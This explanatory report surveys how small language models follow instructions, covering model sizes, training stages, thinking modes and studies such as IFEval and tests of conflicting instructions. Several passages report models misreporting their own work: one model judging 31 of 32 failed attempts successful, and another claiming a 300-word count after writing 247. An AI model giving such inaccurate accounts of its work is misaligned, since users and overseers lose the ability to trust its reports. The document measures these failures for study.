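# How well small language models follow instructions and check themselves, and whether they need further tuning

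## What are small reasoning models, and what is asked of them?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers questions by making such predictions one after another. The best-known language models run in data centres. A small language model is one that can run on a consumer device, such as a phone or a laptop, fast enough to be practical for one user. Many small models are now also reasoning models, which means that their developers have trained them to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Users expect such a model to get a task right and to present the result in the way they specified. When nobody else is likely to check the answer, they also need the model to catch its own mistakes.

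### How small is small?

The definition by device comes from Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, who were comfortable counting most models below 10 billion parameters as small. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, kept the same figure for 2026. This cutoff is a convention, and other papers set it differently. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) puts the published limits at roughly 5 to 10 billion. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites work that counts models of up to about 30 billion as small, and calls only those below 3 billion "tiny". *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, gives 3 billion as the usual upper limit for a small model.

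Memory explains most of this disagreement. In the common 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so the files for the 9-billion-parameter model from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, take up 19.3 gigabytes. A Pixel 10 Pro phone or a basic MacBook Air has only 16 gigabytes of memory. Models of this size therefore usually run on such devices in compressed form, with fewer bits for each parameter, and compression keeps improving. In July 2026 the company PrismML announced a version of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in which each parameter takes one of only two values, apart from some shared scaling factors. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), this shrinks the model from about 54 gigabytes to 3.9, which fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. The compressed model is small by the device definition, despite having 27 billion parameters. The 10-billion mark is therefore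 best read as a rule of thumb for ordinary compression in 2026.

Several current model families fit this description. Qwen3.5 includes models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind offers Gemma 4 in five sizes and intends the two smallest, E2B and E4B, for phones and other mobile devices. The "E" stands for "effective". E2B has 5.1 billion parameters, but more than half are in lookup tables, leaving 2.3 billion for the main computation. The French company Mistral offers Ministral 3 with 3, 8 or 14 billion parameters.

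Models that use only some of their parameters at a time are harder to classify as small or large. Alibaba released one such model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as designed for local deployment. The name refers to 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active at each step, though Qwen's page for the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives the total as 57 billion. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka ran it on a desktop computer and reports in *Blog and Notes* (2026) that it produced text 4.8 times as fast as a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its speed is something like that of a small model, though it needs as much memory as a much larger one.

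### Tokens and training

Suppose a car owner pastes a garage's quote into an assistant on a phone. The quote lists $840 for parts and $420 for labour, and the owner adds, "How much does the repair cost in total? Answer in one sentence, without commas." The software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.5's vocabulary has about 248,000 entries. The model computes a probability for every entry, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

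Writing this way means that delay grows with the number of tokens. Google's *Gemma 4* page for developers lists E2B at 47 tokens a second on the main processor of a Galaxy S26 Ultra phone, after a wait of 1.8 seconds for the first token. At that rate, a dozen tokens take about a quarter of a second and two thousand take about 43 seconds. The model also can't remove a token once it has written it, so an answer that begins "The repair costs $1," has already broken the ban on commas.

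Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, code and other text. At this stage the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, and it might follow a question with another question. Google DeepMind publishes Gemma 4 both in this raw form and in an instruction-tuned form, which is the one people talk to.

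Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example requests paired with good responses. For example, a request containing a garage quote might be paired with a sentence that gives the right total without using commas. In distillation, a small model learns from a stronger model's outputs or token probabilities. *Recipe for Smaller, Capable Models* reports that Mistral made the Ministral 3 models by pruning parts out of a 24-billion-parameter model and then distilling. For reasoning models, the training examples are often long worked solutions, and the small model learns to work step by step by imitating them, according to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025).

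In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying example answers. A program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. For the garage request, the program could compare the number with 1260 and search the sentence for commas. Zhang and colleagues credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with introducing the method in its R1 model. The method needs no human grader, but it works only where a program can check the result. Preference tuning deals with qualities that are harder to define, such as tone or helpfulness. People, or a model standing in for them, choose the better of two responses, and a loss function is used to train the model towards the kind they choose. Developers combine these stages in different orders, and not every model goes through all of them.

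### Thinking traces and extra computation

A reasoning model's thinking trace is the text it writes between the request and the final answer. For the garage quote, the trace might contain the sum of 840 and 420, a reminder that commas are banned, and a decision to write the total as 1260. The trace itself can contain commas, because the owner's rule applies only to the answer. The trace therefore gives the model a place to draft, which it would otherwise lack.

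Most current small models have a setting, known as thinking mode, that lets an app's developer choose whether the model reasons before answering. Thinking is on by default in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and off by default in the 2-billion version, which supports both modes. In Gemma 4, developers turn thinking on by putting a special marker at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that an app places before a conversation. Some newer models have low, medium and high effort settings instead of an on/off switch. A small model's test score therefore means little without the setting used in the test.

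Thinking can take a long time on a small device. Qwen's sample code for the 4-billion-parameter model allows up to 81,920 tokens for a text request with thinking on. A reply that long would take 29 minutes at the phone speed given above, though a typical reply will be far shorter. A model may also be unable to reuse its thinking later in a conversation. Google DeepMind instructs developers to remove old traces before the user's next message, except where the model is using tools. If the car owner asks "Are you sure?", the model receives its earlier answer but not the arithmetic behind it, and has to redo the sum.

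Writing a longer trace is the sequential form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation when answering instead of during training. Each step builds on the one before. Zhang and colleagues write this as n₍t+1₎ = R(n₍t₎, p), where p is the problem, n₍t₎ is the partial solution after t steps, and R is the operation that extends or revises it. An outside program can drive these steps by prompting the model to revise its draft a set number of times, but a reasoning model has learned to carry them out itself and to decide when to stop.

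Parallel test-time scaling means making several separate attempts at the same request and then combining them or picking one. It works well when at least one attempt is likely to be right and the last step is good at finding the right one. The likelihood that at least one attempt is right is called coverage, and researchers report it as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Say the phone produces five answers for the car owner, of which two give the correct total of $1260 and three give $1160. The correct total is covered, but a majority vote selects the wrong one. More attempts would help only if they changed the result of the vote or if a better method than voting made the choice. The two forms of scaling can also be combined, for instance by pursuing several lines of reasoning at once and dropping weak ones before they finish.

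### Four abilities in one request

Even the car owner's simple request requires several abilities that can fail separately. The first two are solving the task and following the format. The reply "The repair costs $1,260 in total" has the right sum but breaks the rule about commas, while "The repair costs $1160 in total" follows the rule but is $100 too low. A benchmark that checks only the format would pass the second reply and fail the first, though most car owners would much prefer the first.

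Developers see the same split in practice. The app in *Less Is More* needed its hints in JSON, a rigid text format that other software can read. Large cloud models almost always return valid JSON when asked. Small models given the same prompt sometimes wrapped the JSON in extra formatting marks, translated the field names into another language or stopped partway through. A program can detect these format errors, but small models also produced valid JSON with the wrong content, which a format check would miss.

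Noticing an error is another ability, and it requires telling wrong answers from correct ones. A model that flags every answer as wrong will catch the $1160 but also reject correct totals. Reasoning models do much of this noticing in the trace, in passages where the model questions or rechecks what it has written, which researchers call reflection. These passages do not prove that the model checked anything, since a model can learn to write "let me double-check" from its training examples and then repeat the same sum.

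A model can notice an error and still fail to repair it. It may recognise that 840 and 420 do not make 1160, then replace the figure with 1240. Or it may find the correct sum but write it as "$1,260", which breaks the required format. The term self-correction is best kept for cases where a model finds its own error and produces the right answer without outside help. This is a demanding standard because the model that made the mistake also has to find it.

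It is unclear whether small models fail in different ways from larger ones or just more often. *Less Is More* argues that they fail in different ways from cloud models and that these failures need different engineering. Suvarna and colleagues used a language model to sort failed attempts at command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing code. Repeating steps, disobeying the specification and checking the work poorly were among the most common failures for both the small models and a much larger one, GLM-5.2, but the small models made each of these mistakes more often. Both accounts may be right, because Suvarna and colleagues tested models with 9 billion parameters, and faults like broken JSON probably become less common as models grow from 1 or 2 billion parameters towards that size.

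### Why people choose small models, and who checks them

Small models are weaker than the best large ones, and much weaker on difficult work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Suvarna and colleagues report scores of 87.4 percent for the best frontier systems and 28.8 percent for the strongest small models. People still choose small models for practical reasons. A large model in the cloud needs a network connection, adds delay, costs money to serve, and may require users to send private material, such as medical letters and bank statements, to somebody else's computer. Google has adapted Gemma 4 E2B to the processor in its Pixel phones for these reasons. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) lists trip planning, recipe suggestions and smart home control among the things a Pixel 10 can then do offline.

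A company that runs a model in the cloud can have a second, stronger model review its answers or take over hard questions. A phone without a connection lacks this safeguard because it has only the small model. A user who asks for a total usually wants to avoid adding up the figures, so an error may go unnoticed and affect whatever the user does next. Errors matter even more when the model acts as an agent, changing files or settings through a series of steps, because each step builds on the last.

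A model's own judgement can offer little protection against its errors. On one command-line task in *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only one of 32 attempts, but when asked to assess them, it judged 31 successful. It had put its chance of success at 18 percent beforehand, so a person relying on the model alone would have had some warning, which the later assessment then contradicted. On another task, it estimated an 88 percent chance of success before starting and then failed all 32 times, so its estimate gave no warning. These two cases were chosen to illustrate the point, and the averages are less extreme.

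## How often do small models follow instructions?

Rules such as a ban on commas or a limit of one sentence are convenient for measuring instruction following because a program can check them without understanding the answer. On the best-known test that uses such rules, small models with at least 4 billion parameters now score about as well as much larger ones. The small models do worse when an instruction conflicts with their usual behavior, and a slight change in wording can make them fail an instruction they would otherwise follow.

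### How IFEval works

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test as IFEval. It has 541 prompts, each with an ordinary task, such as writing a blog post, and at least one verifiable constraint, meaning one that a program can check. The 25 types of constraint include setting the number of words, sentences, paragraphs or bullet points, requiring or forbidding certain words, specifying the language, asking for JSON, and banning commas, as the car owner did. To build the prompts, the researchers attached one to three random constraints to each task, used a language model to filter out illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand.

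Under strict scoring, the program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. A model that ends an email with the required postscript but puts it in bold will fail, because the asterisks that mark bold type prevent a match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, for which the program also checks versions of the response without the asterisks, the first line or the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. Loose scoring can be too lenient, since removing a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit.

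Both scores come in a per-instruction and a per-prompt form. Suppose a model meets two of the three constraints in one prompt and the only constraint in another. It has met three of four constraints, so it scores 75 percent per instruction. It has fully satisfied one of two prompts, so it scores 50 percent per prompt. In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 83.6 percent per instruction and 76.9 percent per prompt under strict scoring. Google's PaLM 2 S scored 55.8 and 43.1 percent.

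IFEval scores only whether a reply meets the prompt's constraints. One of its prompts is the question of who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered in fewer than 487 words. Any reply under that limit passes, even if it names the wrong person.

### Current scores

Qwen reports IFEval scores of 89.8 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 91.5 for the 9-billion version, compared with 88.9 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters. These differences are too small to rank the models. If the figures are strict per-prompt scores, which developers commonly report, the gap between the 9-billion model and GPT-OSS-120B is 14 of 541 prompts, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

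The test still clearly separates very small models. With thinking off, Qwen reports scores of 61.2 for its 2-billion-parameter model and 52.1 for its 0.8-billion-parameter model, though thinking changes both considerably. Top models also have a little room to improve. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.9 percent for GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model.

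The prompts have been public since 2023, so high scores may partly come from training on the same types of constraint. On IFBench, a newer test with different constraints, Qwen reports that GPT-OSS-120B scored 69.0, ahead of the 9-billion-parameter model at 64.5 and the 4-billion-parameter model at 59.2.

### Instructions that conflict with the task

Most IFEval constraints let the model do the task in its usual way and only restrict how it presents the result. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested instructions that conflict with the task itself. They gave five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the same items with an ordinary instruction and with a conflicting one. The conflicting instruction was to pick an incorrect option for multiple-choice questions, report the opposite sentiment for short texts with a positive or negative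 tone, and return twice the answer for arithmetic word problems. They used three datasets for each task and three wordings of each instruction.

A model that cannot answer a question may pick a wrong option by accident, which would look like obedience. The failure rate therefore covers only the items that the model gets right under the ordinary instruction:

failure rate = P(ŷₙ = y | ŷₛ = y) = (items right under both instructions) ÷ (items right under the ordinary instruction)

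Here y is the correct answer, ŷₛ is the model's answer under the ordinary instruction, and ŷₙ is its answer under the conflicting one. For example, on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 school science questions, the 0.8-billion model answered about 287 correctly, averaged over the three wordings. When told to pick an incorrect option, it still chose the correct one for about 203 of those 287, a failure rate of roughly 71 percent. It also chose the correct option for about 33 questions it had got wrong under the ordinary instruction, but the formula excludes these. The 27-billion model answered about 484 questions correctly and, under the conflicting instruction, repeated the correct option for only 7 of them, or 1.4 percent.

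The table gives the failure rates that Farajidizaji and Raina found, in percent.

| Task and dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: RACE-Middle | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Multiple choice: ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Multiple choice: OpenBookQA | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Sentiment: Multi-class Sentiment | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
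| Sentiment: Rotten Tomatoes | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Sentiment: FinancialPhraseBank | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Arithmetic: MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Arithmetic: Calc-asdiv-a | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Arithmetic: MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The largest model does far better than the smallest on every dataset, but performance does not improve steadily with size. On all three multiple-choice sets, the 2-billion model fails more often than the 0.8-billion one, although it can answer more of the questions correctly. The 9-billion model does worse than the 4-billion one on two of the sentiment sets. On MultiArith, the failure rate rises again at 27 billion parameters: the 9-billion model repeated the original answer on about 7 of the 141 problems it could solve, and the 27-billion model on about 31 of 175. This is weak evidence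 that the largest model has a general problem with doubling, because MultiArith has only 180 problems and the other two arithmetic sets show no comparable rise.

Averages also hide how much the wording matters for mid-sized models. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate has a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. With only three values, the best and worst wordings must differ by more than 80 points. The model could comply almost every time with one wording and hardly ever with another that means the same.

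Farajidizaji and Raina collected the answers in a way that makes the task harder than it sounds. For multiple choice, they switched thinking off and compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the first token, instead of letting the model write a reply. The model had to find the correct answer and avoid choosing it in one step, even though one of the prompt wordings explicitly calls for working out the correct option first. They read the sentiment labels in the same way, while the arithmetic prompts allowed a written reply but no explanation. Qwen3.5-4B thinks by default, so its 81 percent failure rate on RACE-Middle was measured in a faster setting than the one it normally runs in. The rates provide little evidence of how these models would do if they could reason before answering.

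The arithmetic scores have a different weakness. The formula counts a failure only when the model repeats the original answer, so any other number passes, including a wrong attempt at doubling. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the original MultiArith problems, and its 21.5 percent failure rate comes from two or three of them. Low failure rates in arithmetic are therefore weak evidence that a model followed the instruction, at least for the smaller models.

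The instructions are also unnatural, because people seldom want a wrong answer. Training pushes models towards right answers, so the experiment measures how well a model can override a strong tendency. Some real requests do call for wrong answers, such as when a teacher wants plausible wrong options for a quiz. But a model that fails here might still follow other instructions, such as a word limit.

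### The same request in other words

Dong and colleagues used more ordinary requests to test how sensitive models are to wording. They had one language model write nine close variants of each of the 541 IFEval prompts and another screen them for errors. Three variants reword the request, three add a compatible requirement, and three change a detail of the constraint or the task, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". On the main score, reliable@10, a model gets credit for a group of ten prompts only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

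All 46 models scored lower by this measure. GPT-5 fell from 95.9 to 78.4 percent, a relative drop of 18.3 percent. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that Dong and colleagues name, fell from 58.0 to 22.2 percent, a relative drop of 61.8 percent. Rewording alone accounts for part of these drops. When each group contained only the original prompt and its three rewordings, GPT-5 passed 90.4 percent of groups and Qwen3-0.6B passed 41.4 percent.

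Some drop is unavoidable because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If each of GPT-5's replies had an independent 95.9 percent chance of passing, all ten would pass in only about 66 percent of groups. GPT-5 actually scored 78.4 percent, which means its failures cluster in certain groups. A user who sends a single prompt has a chance of failure closer to the ordinary rate. The stricter score matters more to a developer whose users will phrase one kind of request in many ways.

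A pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten. When the limit rose from "at most 600" to "at most 610", the model failed on many of the prompts, although the new limit is easier to meet. The models were also poor at predicting such failures. When Qwen3-8B rated its own chance of following each prompt, it rated a prompt it would follow above one it would not in only 55 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations ranked 76 percent of pairs correctly.

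Dong and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of four models, which usually made them more reliable. The improvement was clearest in GPT-5-mini, but Qwen3-32B got worse. All four models either run in the cloud or have at least 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to models small enough to run on a phone.

Rejection sampling worked better, and the study did test it on small models. In this method, the model generates several replies to each prompt and a program picks one that meets the constraints. With three replies per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both passed more complete groups than Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in the study, which scored 71.0 percent with one reply. The gains levelled off at around twelve replies. This comparison favours the small models, because they had more attempts and the selecting program applied the same kind of check as the test. The method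 is still realistic for simple constraints. An app can count words or search for commas on the phone itself if it first recognises the rule in the user's request, though the method takes a few times more computation.

### Letters, digits and Roman numerals

A model that follows instructions should handle multiple-choice options equally well whether they are labelled with letters, digits or Roman numerals, because the labels carry no meaning. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2026) tested this on 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the same options under each kind of label, with an instruction such as "Respond with only the Roman numeral". On MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 hard exam questions, the models used a permitted label in 98.8 percent of replies when the labels were digits, 51.2 percent when they were letters and 44.1 percent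 when they were Roman numerals.

When the model failed to answer with a letter as instructed, it wrote a digit more than half the time. Qwen2.5-3B gave a valid letter in only 7.1 percent of its replies, but a letter or a digit in 96.9 percent. It nearly always chose an answer, but usually labelled it with a digit. This resembles the way small Qwen3.5 models choose the right option when told to choose a wrong one, though here the habit affects only the form of the answer.

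In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of replies with a valid letter rose from 7.1 percent at 3 billion parameters to 84.7 percent at 7 billion. In Meta's Llama family, the smaller models did better. Those with 1 and 3 billion parameters used a valid letter about 90 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 32.2 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Microsoft's Phi-3 models almost never produced a valid letter at either 3.8 or 14 billion parameters, while OLMo-2, with 1 billion parameters, did so in 99.9 percent of replies.

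Showing the 20 models three worked examples of the required format did not reliably help, but it made a great difference for some. Llama 3.1 8B answered with a valid letter 15.0 percent of the time without the examples and 79.1 percent with them, so it could answer with letters and had mainly failed to pick up the format from the instruction.

Lim and Lim ran every model in 4-bit compression, which is typical for models used on a device but may have added errors. They tested the largest models on only about 600 of the questions. They accepted only the bare label, so a reply that gave the right letter and then explained it counted as a failure.

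### Clinical questions on an ordinary computer

How strictly replies are scored matters a good deal, as a comparison with a medical study shows. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) ran five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on a consumer processor. Each model received 200 questions from each of three medical datasets, and every question came in five styles, including a formal one, a plain one and one that told the model to play a physician. MedQA and MedMCQA call for a letter from A to D, and PubMedQA calls for yes, no or maybe. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained no usable answer.

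| Model | Parameters | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8B | 10.5 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7B | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Meditron | 7B | 22.8 | 22.4 | 99.0 |

Phi-3 Mini almost never passed Lim and Lim's letter test, but in Hariprasad's test it gave a usable letter at least about nine times out of ten. The two tests used different questions and different scoring, with Hariprasad accepting the first standalone letter anywhere in the reply. Phi-3 Mini probably gives a letter most of the time but surrounds it with other text. The extra text would break software that expects a single character, though a human reader would hardly mind it.

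Size did not predict the failures. Mistral 7B produced unusable answers more often than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, which are less than half its size. But the study tested only one model from each family, so the effect of size cannot be separated from the models' other differences. Meditron is a special case because its developers trained a Llama 2 model further on medical text without instruction tuning. Its 99 percent failure rate on PubMedQA shows that training on medical text alone does not teach a model to answer yes, no or maybe.

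Some of these failures are not really failures to follow instructions. The software cut every reply off after ten tokens, so a model that began with a polite introduction could run out of space before it reached the answer. One of the five styles gave only the question and the options, with no explicit instruction to follow.

Gemma 2 followed the answer format well and rarely gave an unusable reply, but it had the lowest accuracy of the four instruction-tuned models on all three datasets. On 77 of the 200 MedQA questions, it chose the same wrong option in all five prompt styles. Phi-3 Mini was much more sensitive to prompt style. Its MedQA accuracy was 48.0 percent with the bare question and 26.5 percent when the prompt asked it to play a physician.

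### What size explains and what training explains

The effect of size is clearest within a single family, where developers train the models in similar ways. Larger Qwen3.5 models are far better at setting aside a habit, and much of that gain comes between 2 and 9 billion parameters, a range in which models still count as small. The jump in valid letters between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B falls in the same range. Size matters much less for ordinary constraints such as word limits, at least above 4 billion parameters, since Qwen3.5-4B matches a model thirty times as large on IFEval.

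Training can matter more than size when comparing model families. The best evidence comes from comparing versions of a model that are the same size. Lim and Lim found that the share of valid Roman numerals rose from 2.9 to 20.2 to 58.1 percent across three versions of Mistral 7B. Dong and colleagues also found an improvement between two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, from 57.1 percent of complete groups for version 3.1 to 71.0 percent for version 3.3.

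It is harder to say which part of the training is responsible. Hariprasad suggests that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 kept to the format because their developers had tuned them on a wider variety of instructions. This is plausible, but it is based on published descriptions of the models, not on an experiment. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) offers some support for the idea that variety helps. Selecting a smaller, better set of training examples improved results on knowledge tests but not on IFEval, where training on the full set worked best.

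To test the effect of training, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 312 steps on two different sets of examples. General instruction data slightly lowered the model's reliability across reworded prompts. Close variants of IFEval prompts, paired with replies that had passed the check, raised it steadily to more than 45 percent. The training prompts came from the same source as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with these requests.

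## Does thinking first help a small model obey instructions?

Thinking mode lets a model plan its answer and compare it with the request before replying. In the most controlled comparison so far, it changed how well models followed instructions very little on average, because it fixed some replies and spoiled about as many others. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step usually made them follow instructions less well. The results also depend on how the software picks each token, which weakens some of the published conclusions.

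### The same model with thinking on and off

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested the same models with thinking on and off, because comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would mix the effect of thinking with the effect of different training. It ran five Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on the 541 IFEval prompts. The software turned thinking off by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the reply and changed nothing else. The checker received only the final answer.

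All five models passed fewer prompts with thinking on, but the drops were only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. Many more individual results changed, with 10 to 20 percent of prompts passing in one mode and failing in the other. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 45 prompts passed only with thinking on, and about 64 passed only with it off. Individual results changed just as often for four other models, from Tencent's Hunyuan family, but three of them gained 1.5 to 3.3 points with thinking on. The fourth, with 7 billion parameters, had the same score in both modes, although nearly a quarter of its results changed.

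None of these nine changes in the average is large enough on its own to rule out chance. The flips are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Dong and colleagues found that rewording a request can turn a pass into a failure, and switching modes may partly act as a similar small disturbance. Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 runs with two other random seeds and got nearly the same differences. This is a weak check because the study used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so changing the seed has almost no effect.

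Greedy decoding also works poorly with thinking mode. Qwen warns that combining the two in its Qwen3 models can worsen results and cause endless repetition, and recommends choosing tokens with some controlled randomness instead. The developers followed that advice in their own tests and got the opposite result. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports higher IFEval scores with thinking on at every size. The table shows the percentage of prompts passed in each study under strict scoring.

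| Model | Senthil Kumar, thinking off | Senthil Kumar, thinking on | Yang and colleagues, thinking off | Yang and colleagues, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 68.2 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 70.6 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 73.8 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2 | 73.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |

Senthil Kumar's scores are lower than the developers' in both modes, so the two setups must differ in some way that affects more than thinking. But the gap is larger with thinking on (9 to 14 points) than with thinking off (6 to 8 points), as expected if greedy decoding damages the traces in particular. The developers' comparison also has a weakness, because Yang and colleagues used different sampling settings for the two modes and penalised repeated tokens only with thinking off. Some IFEval prompts require the model to repeat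 text, so the penalty may have lowered the scores with thinking off. Thinking probably has little effect on the overall IFEval score of Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters. It could help or hurt the smallest model, depending on the settings.

Turning thinking off does not always stop a model from reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote reflective phrases in its answers to mathematics and science questions with thinking off, while the older Qwen2.5-7B wrote none. On tasks like these, comparing thinking on with thinking off therefore shows the effect of more reasoning versus less.

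### Counting and exact form

Thinking may still help with some constraints and hurt with others. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of constraint into three groups. The five planning constraints apply to the whole reply and include limits on the number of words or how often a letter appears. The nine precision constraints require an exact form that one wrong token can break, such as writing only in lowercase, ending with a set phrase or avoiding commas. The other eleven are neutral. The car owner's ban on commas is a precision constraint, and the limit of one sentence is a neutral one.

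With thinking on, the Qwen3 models met more planning constraints and fewer precision constraints. This result is partly circular, because Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing which results improved and which got worse. The group labels are also imprecise. Counting sentences, paragraphs or bullet points seems to need as much planning as counting words, but Senthil Kumar put those constraints in the neutral group because their results did not consistently improve or worsen.

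The Hunyuan models provide a fairer test because the constraint groups were fixed before the study applied them to this family. With thinking on, all four models did better on planning constraints, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and worse on precision constraints, by 5.3 to 9.6 points. These averages weight rare and common constraints equally, so a few prompts can change them substantially. Both families answered the same 541 prompts, and the pattern might differ on other prompts.

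Other evidence also suggests that thinking first can hurt performance on tasks that need precision. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks that involve individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9 percent without thinking and 81.9 percent with it, while thinking made no difference to Gemma 4 31B's score. Even with ordinary compression, both models are too large to count as small.

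The claim that thinking helps a model plan is less certain. On Yang and colleagues' in-house creative writing test, where the score depends on how close the text comes to a requested length, Qwen3-32B scored 87.3 with thinking off and 73.5 with it on. IFEval usually sets a minimum or maximum word count, which leaves much more room for error than a target. Thinking may help a model write enough without helping it stop at the right point.

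### When the trace discusses the rule

A model can also discuss a rule at length in its trace without obeying it in the answer. Senthil Kumar asked Qwen3-1.7B for two poems totaling at least 300 words. The model planned 150 words for each, wrote 247 in all, and added a note giving the word count as 300. Qwen3-4B had to write a staff evaluation form in which the letter "i" appeared fewer than six times. In its trace, it checked the planned headings letter by letter, sometimes wrongly, and counted five. The finished form contained 69 because the model had not counted most of the text that would go under the headings.

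To see how common this is, Senthil Kumar split each trace into overlapping passages, used a small search model to score how closely each passage matched the constraint, and kept each trace's highest score. For planning constraints, the correlation between this score and success was about 0.02, so the score was almost useless for predicting whether the answer would comply. The correlation was about 0.15 for neutral constraints and −0.05 for precision constraints. A second similarity measure gave 0.21 for precision constraints, so that result depends on the method. Both methods measure only whether the trace was on the subject, not whether it reasoned correctly about the rule.

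Senthil Kumar then used activation patching, a technique for finding which internal signals influence a model's behaviour. For each constraint that a model met in one mode but not the other, Senthil Kumar recorded the model's activations as it read the prompt in the mode that had passed. The model then wrote a new reply in the mode that had failed, with the recorded activations replacing those of one component in one layer. In the four models with up to 14 billion parameters, a patch repaired on average 32 to 58 percent of the precision failures and 14 to 40 percent of the planning failures. Senthil Kumar takes this as a sign that the gains on planning constraints depend more on writing the trace, while precision failures can often be repaired by patching in activations from when the model reads the prompt.

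There is reason to doubt this interpretation. The input is identical in both modes until after the user's request, where an empty thinking block appears if thinking is off. Qwen3 doesn't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so its activations for the shared text should also be identical, apart from rounding. The patch covers only this shared text, so it should transfer almost nothing. The repair rates were also nearly the same for different kinds of component. Rounding differences alone might explain the results, because a tiny change can alter much of a long reply. The study reran the precision failures with thinking on, which produces much more text and gives such changes more chances to affect the result. Until someone tests this, the patching adds little to the simpler comparison of scores.

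### Asking an ordinary model to reason

Developers can also ask for reasoning in the prompt instead of using a built-in thinking mode. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 20 models, using IFEval and ComplexBench. ComplexBench is a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints depend on one another. In the paper's first version, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when told to reason step by step, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench.

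The drops were often much larger than those in Senthil Kumar's study. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent on IFEval. Most of these models had no special training in reasoning, and asking them to reason first also changed the prompt. When Li and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its built-in thinking mode, thinking lowered the score only from 90.6 to 90.2. Results from prompted reasoning are therefore a poor guide to how a built-in thinking mode will affect instruction following.

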